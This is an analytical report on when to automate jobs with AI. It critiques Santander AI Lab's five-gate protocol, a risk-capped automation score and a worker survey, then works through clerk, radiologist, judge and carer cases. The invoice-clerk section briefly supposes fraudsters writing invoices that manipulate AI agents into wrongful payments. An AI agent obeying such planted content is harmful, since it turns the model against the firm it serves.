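Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), in *When Not to Automate*, argue that firms usually judge automation by cost, speed and error rates, and so overlook risks that take years to appear. Their protocol puts a role through five gates in order and stops at the first one the role fails. That gate determines what happens to the role. They work at Santander's AI Lab, but the protocol is research, not the bank's official policy.

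| Gate | What it measures | Needed to pass | Outcome if the role fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Net benefit | Saving from automation | At least 15% | Preserve |
| 2. Tacit knowledge | Know-how the firm would lose for good | Below 0.70 | Preserve |
| 3. Resilience | How badly the firm would cope if the AI failed | Below 0.70 | Preserve |
| 4. Regulation | Legal demands for human oversight, and the cost of restoring it | Below 0.70 | Hybrid |
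| 5. Trust | Damage to relations with customers and staff | Below 0.70 | Augment |

"Preserve" means that a person keeps the role. In a hybrid role, AI does the work and a person supervises, while in an augmented role, the person decides with AI's help. If a role passes all five gates, the firm calculates a weighted average of the four risk scores. The role becomes hybrid if the average is 0.60 or more; otherwise, the firm can automate it and reassess every quarter. This check is for roles with several moderate risks, such as one that scores 0.65 on all four, which would pass every gate but become hybrid because of its average.

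Each risk score runs from 0 to 1 and has three components. For tacit knowledge, the formula is

risk = 0.4 × (1 − codifiability) + 0.3 × irreversibility + 0.3 × criticality

Codifiability is the share of the role's judgment that someone could write down as rules. Irreversibility depends on how long a replacement would need to learn the work and whether only a few people know it. Criticality depends on how serious errors are and how many other tasks rely on the role.

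Entering invoices passes easily. The work is fully documented and needs no expert judgment, people could do it by hand if the software failed, and automation halves the cost. Its scores are 0.00 for tacit knowledge, 0.23 for resilience, 0.07 for regulation and 0.13 for trust, so the weighted average is

0.30 × 0.00 + 0.25 × 0.23 + 0.30 × 0.07 + 0.15 × 0.13 ≈ 0.10

and the firm can automate the role. Different weights wouldn't change this, because a weighted average can't exceed its largest component, which here is 0.23.

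Incident triage (deciding what to deal with first when a firm's software breaks down) has the same 50% saving but a resilience risk of 0.82. There is no manual fallback, the firm can tolerate only an hour's interruption, and five other automated systems depend on the work. A person keeps the role because an AI system might fail along with the systems it was supposed to help restore.

Approving loans in Britain scores 0.85 for regulation, partly on the assumption that the law requires human involvement. AI therefore makes the decisions and a person supervises. An adviser in a bank branch scores 0.90 for trust because customers meet the adviser in person and expect a human, so the adviser still makes the decisions, with help from AI. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues used these two roles to illustrate single risks, so both outcomes depend on the role passing the earlier gates.

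### Problems with the scores

The scores look more precise than they are. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues set the weights and thresholds by consensus within their lab, without data on what happened to firms that automated. The roles are simplified profiles, and the researchers calibrated the 0.60 threshold on four of them, so those four can't also be used to test it. A comparison with past automation decisions is under way but has no results yet. No one has measured how closely two analysts would agree on inputs such as the effect on staff morale, which they rate from 1 to 5.

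The trust score also mixes the interests of people who receive a service with those of people who provide it, since 30% of it depends on staff morale and the number of employees in the role. In the lab's example of coaching for managers, 50 employees hold similar positions and the trust risk is 0.83, so the role stays with people. With five employees and everything else unchanged, the formula gives 0.68. The role would then pass every gate and the final check, and the firm would automate it, although the loss of a human coach would be the same for each manager. The number of jobs is relevant to protecting workers, but it has no bearing on whether managers need a person to talk to.

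The order of the gates can perversely give a person a smaller part in a role when there is an additional reason for caution. Suppose a loan officer in a small branch both approves loans and advises customers face to face, and her role scores 0.85 for regulation and 0.90 for trust. The role fails at the regulation gate, so AI makes the decisions and she supervises. If the regulatory risk had been low, the role would have failed only at the trust gate, and she would have kept making the decisions.

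One component of the resilience score seems backwards. A role in which someone currently detects new kinds of threat scores about 0.17 lower than one in which nobody does, yet losing that person would presumably do more harm. The researchers may have meant this component to describe what remains after automation.

The protocol's largest gap concerns quality. By default, the first gate compares only a case's current cost with its cost using AI. An AI system that cost as much as the staff and made half as many errors would fail this gate unless the firm put a price on the improvement. The protocol allows the firm to do that only at this gate, so even if AI triage would halve a firm's outages, the resilience risk would still be 0.82 and a person would keep the role.

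A fixed threshold has some merit, since a firm may be right to refuse everyday gains that come with a small chance of ruin. But the threshold stays the same whether the gain is trivial or enormous. The hybrid outcome has a related weakness. It assumes that a human supervisor helps, but a reviewer can make an accurate system less accurate.

The protocol's default assumption is that resilience risk falls by 0.02 a year as AI becomes more reliable. At that rate, incident triage would still score 0.72 after five years and stay with a person. The rate is another of the lab's own estimates, and it looks slow compared with recent progress in AI.

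The protocol also usefully calls for a warning when a firm automates tasks that account for at least 80% of the working time in a process, because the whole process may become impossible to run by hand even if each step is safe to automate. The warning doesn't apply if regulation requires a person at one of the steps. That exception is hard to defend, since someone legally required to supervise credit scoring may not know how to do the other four steps of issuing a loan.

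A rival method has a stricter version of the problem with quality. Gao and Huang (2026), in *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability*, had four language models rate 2,087 work activities for how well AI could do them and how much harm a failure could cause. If a failure could lead to serious litigation, the activity's automation score can't exceed 0.3, and if it could injure or kill someone, the score is zero. Their finding that high-stakes care work resists automation follows largely from this rule. The rule ignores how often people fail at the same work, so an activity would still score zero even if AI made a tenth as many fatal mistakes as doctors. The rule may be a fair way to predict what firms will do when they fear lawsuits, but it is a poor guide to what they should do.

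### What workers and AI experts disagree about

Neither method includes asking the people who do the work. Shao and colleagues at Stanford did so in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, using what they call the Human Agency Scale. It has five levels of human involvement in a task:

- H1: AI handles the task alone.
- H2: AI needs a little human input to do its best work.
- H3: A person and AI work as equal partners and do better than either alone.
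- H4: AI can't complete the task without human input.
- H5: AI can't function without continuous human involvement.

In early 2025, 1,500 workers in 104 occupations rated how much collaboration the tasks in their own occupation would need, and 52 AI experts rated what was technically feasible. The two groups chose the same level for only 26.9% of the 844 tasks. Workers chose a higher level than the experts for 47.5% of the tasks and a lower one for about a quarter.

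Some of the widest disagreements were over work that experts thought AI could do alone (H1). Bookkeeping clerks most often chose H2 for such work, and financial examiners, who check that banks follow the rules, chose H4. Aerospace engineers, by contrast, chose H3 for tasks that experts mostly put at H5.

Workers may know about exceptions that a task description leaves out, while experts may know more about what AI can do. When the researchers interviewed workers about using AI, 28% expressed worries or other negative feelings. Of those, 45% distrusted its accuracy or reliability, 23% feared replacement, and 16% thought it lacked human qualities. The scale doesn't separate these concerns, so a worker who chooses H4 may think AI will make mistakes, want to keep her job, or believe that a person ought to be involved.

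The wording of the question makes the ratings harder to interpret. The researchers treat them as the level of involvement workers want, but they asked how much collaboration would be "needed" to complete the task effectively, which depends partly on what AI can do.

H3 was the most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations. By definition, H3 requires synergy, which people and AI don't achieve on average in experiments. So the ratings show that many workers want a partnership, but an employer would still have to test whether one produces better work. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) similarly notes that this kind of research mostly examines what workers want AI to do, not what happens once a firm has installed it. The expert ratings are also out of date, and the survey covered only tasks that people can do on a computer.

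Employers still have a reason to consult workers, because AI can do some tasks that workers would rather keep. In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) surveyed 202 workers, who associated the tasks most exposed to AI with creativity, happiness and freedom. The less exposed tasks involved more personal contact and awareness of other people's emotions. An employer that automates whatever it can may leave its staff with work they enjoy less, which is a drawback even if customers never notice.

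### Six questions, in order

This report combines the evidence and arguments so far into the questions below. These questions are not an established method, and nobody has tested them as a set.

1. How good is AI at the whole role, compared with the people who would otherwise do it?
2. What do errors cost, and can anyone see them and undo them?
3. Does a human reviewer make the results more accurate?
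4. What skill would people lose, and would anyone need it?
5. Is a person's presence part of what people want from the role?
6. Does somebody have to answer for the decisions, and who could?

Questions 1 to 4 are about performance, so their answers will change as AI does. They come first because trials and records can largely answer them, and because there is little point in debating whether a machine should hold a role it does badly. Questions 5 and 6 need answers even if AI does the role perfectly. Unlike at one of Santander's gates, no single answer is a veto, so whoever decides can accept a loss on one question for a gain on another. They should state how large a loss is acceptable. The questions leave out the worker's own need for a job, which a government can often meet better with compensation or temporary protection.

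The comparison in question 1 has to be with the people who are actually available. If a care agency can't fill a post, the alternative to AI is leaving the post vacant.

Two proposals for delegating work to AI agents bear on question 2. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) lists the severity of failure, the ease of verifying the result and the possibility of reversing it among the features of a task that matter. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (2026) would rule out an agent altogether if nobody can verify the outcome, or if its actions are irreversible or high-stakes. That is a sensible precaution for a software team choosing a design, but it is too strict for deciding who should hold a role, because surgery is irreversible whoever performs it. A fairer comparison is

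expected harm per case = error rate × share of errors nobody catches in time × cost of an uncaught error

Suppose a clerk makes 20 errors in 1,000 invoices and colleagues miss 10% of them, so 2 get through. An AI system makes only 10 errors in the same invoices, but they look more plausible and colleagues miss 40% of them, so 4 get through. If each missed error does the same harm, the AI system does twice as much harm as the clerk, despite making half as many errors.

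An employer can answer question 3 with the same planted-error test that a bank could use on its loan officers. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI agents, recommends recording error rates and how often reviewers accept wrong output, and adjusting an agent's independence accordingly. It also recommends making it easy to return work to people, because organisations under pressure to be productive tend to delegate more and more. A reviewer who doesn't improve accuracy may still be needed under question 6, but the employer should be honest about why she is there.

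Question 4 depends on whether people could relearn the skill before a failure did serious harm. The best evidence on question 5 is what people choose when the options are real and honestly labelled. Question 6 depends on whether compensation from an organisation would be enough, or whether a person with the power to change each decision has to answer for it.

### An invoice clerk

AI should probably take over most of an invoice clerk's work. A firm can run the software alongside the clerk for a few months and compare the results. Many errors will also surface because underpaid suppliers complain, but overpaid suppliers may keep quiet, and money sent to a fraudster often can't be recovered. So the firm should keep someone to check new suppliers and changes of bank details, preferably by phoning a number it already has. These checks provide information that isn't on the invoice, whereas having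 someone reread every invoice adds little.

The skill is easy to relearn, suppliers don't care who types in the figures, and the firm is liable for its payments in any case. This is close to the H2 that bookkeeping clerks chose and slightly more cautious than Santander's verdict on invoice entry, in which AI does all the work.

Firms could drop the remaining check if AI could confirm bank details through a channel that fraudsters couldn't imitate. But people would have to check far more payments if fraudsters learned to write invoices that manipulated AI agents, because a trick that worked once might work on every firm using the same model.

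### A radiologist

Radiologists should keep their role for now, but they needn't read every scan. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *This job has become the ultimate case study for why AI won't replace human workers* that radiologists also examine patients, make diagnoses and write reports. US employment in radiology is projected to grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations.

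Breast screening has some of the best evidence on how many human readers are needed. In a Swedish trial with 105,934 women, half had standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* explains that, for the other half, AI scored the mammograms from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those with scores up to 9, and two read the rest. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that screening with AI reduced the reading work by 44% and found 29% more cancers.

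The trial also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between one screening and the next. HealthDay's *AI supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) gives rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The difference is about 11 women in the whole trial and could be due to chance, so the safe conclusion is that replacing most second readers with AI did no harm. A radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial can't show what would happen if nobody did.

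Some hospitals may soon face this question with mammograms. TechRepublic's *AI Can Now Clear Some Mammograms Without a Radiologist’s Review* (2026) reports that the Berlin company Vara received European certification in September for a system that can declare some mammograms normal on its own. The system fully automates one decision for some patients. Other products leave the decision with the radiologist, such as the software Hall (2026) describes, which drafts chest X-ray reports for a radiologist to approve.

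Whether to let AI clear the easiest mammograms depends on what a radiologist would add by also reading them. Suppose AI clears 10,000, and three of those women have a cancer that shows on the scan. A radiologist who read all 10,000 might find one of the three and call back 100 healthy women for further tests. Finding that cancer earlier is valuable, but if the radiologist would find two otherwise missed cancers by spending the same hours on difficult scans, reading the easy ones would leave more cancers undetected. These numbers are invented, and a screening programme would need real ones before it stopped having radiologists read the easy scans.

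The other questions give some reason for caution. A missed cancer may go unnoticed for a year or more, and by then it can be too late to undo the harm. Radiologists who stop seeing normal scans might become worse at recognizing abnormal ones, so they should probably keep reading a sample. Patients rarely meet the person who reads their mammogram, so presence matters little until there is bad news to deliver. A hospital can compensate a patient for a missed cancer, and it is unclear whether she needs a particular reader to blame.

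The answer for reading scans would change if AI alone matched radiologists in a large trial that included difficult cases. Hospitals would then need radiologists mainly for examining patients, carrying out procedures and advising other doctors. People would keep doing that work until AI, and in some cases robots, could do it.

### A family-court judge

A judge who decides where a child will live should keep the role, and better AI would do less to change this than in the other cases. It is hard even to define how good AI is at the work. If a court sends a boy to live with his father, nobody learns how he would have fared with his mother. A researcher could count how often AI agreed with judges, but that would reward it for copying their mistakes. A court that changes its order later can't give back the years a child spent in the wrong home. Not knowing how the other choice would have turned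 out also makes it almost impossible to measure whether a human reviewer would improve on AI's decisions.

A custody decision also depends partly on values. One parent may offer a more settled home and the other a closer relationship, and data can't determine how much each should count. The parent who loses has good reason to want a hearing before someone who must explain the decision and whose ruling a higher court can overturn. If judges only approved AI's recommendations, they might eventually lose the ability to conduct such a hearing, and a court can't hire replacements from another industry.

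AI could still do much of the surrounding work. It could put years of messages in order, calculate maintenance payments and draft an agreement for parents who agree. A court could let software approve simple agreements about money if either parent could ask for a judge. If families wait a year for a hearing, a quick provisional recommendation from AI may be better than leaving the child's life unsettled, provided a judge hears any objection soon afterwards.

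A large improvement in AI's ability to forecast serious harm would most challenge the case for keeping human judges. Suppose AI could identify violent parents far more reliably than judges can. It would be hard to defend a judge who ignored its forecasts, so AI should do the forecasting and the judge should decide how to act on it. If judges then kept overriding correct warnings and children were hurt as a result, the case for leaving them the final decision would weaken considerably. The parent is the one who mainly benefits from having a judge who can answer for the decision, while the child suffers most if it is wrong. A defender of human judges would have to explain why the parent's claim should outweigh the child's.

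### A home carer

The Human Agency Scale survey left out physical work, and Gao and Huang's finding about care follows mostly from their scoring rule, so neither offers much guidance about home carers. The role includes lifting, washing and feeding, none of which a software agent can do. A fall can cause permanent injury, and a client with dementia may be unable to report a problem. A remote supervisor might spot a fall on a camera, but too late to prevent it. So a person should hold the role for now, using machines for reminders, monitoring and help with lifting.

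A person's presence matters more in home care than in the other three cases, but it matters more for some tasks than others. An old man may look forward to his carer's visit because it is the only conversation he has all day, yet prefer a machine to help him in the bathroom. He is the best judge of that as long as he can express a view. Someone also has to be accountable for neglect, but the care agency can be if a named person there sees what happens in the home and can act on it.

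If a robot could lift and wash people as safely as a trained carer, clients who preferred it, or who couldn't get a carer, should be free to use it for those tasks. A more skilful robot would help less with company, because a client who wants another person to care about him wouldn't get that from a machine that feels nothing. He might reasonably reconsider if there were good evidence that the machine did feel something. Until then, an agency that brings in robots should guarantee some hours with a person to each client who wants them, since otherwise robots are likely to become the only service because they are cheaper.
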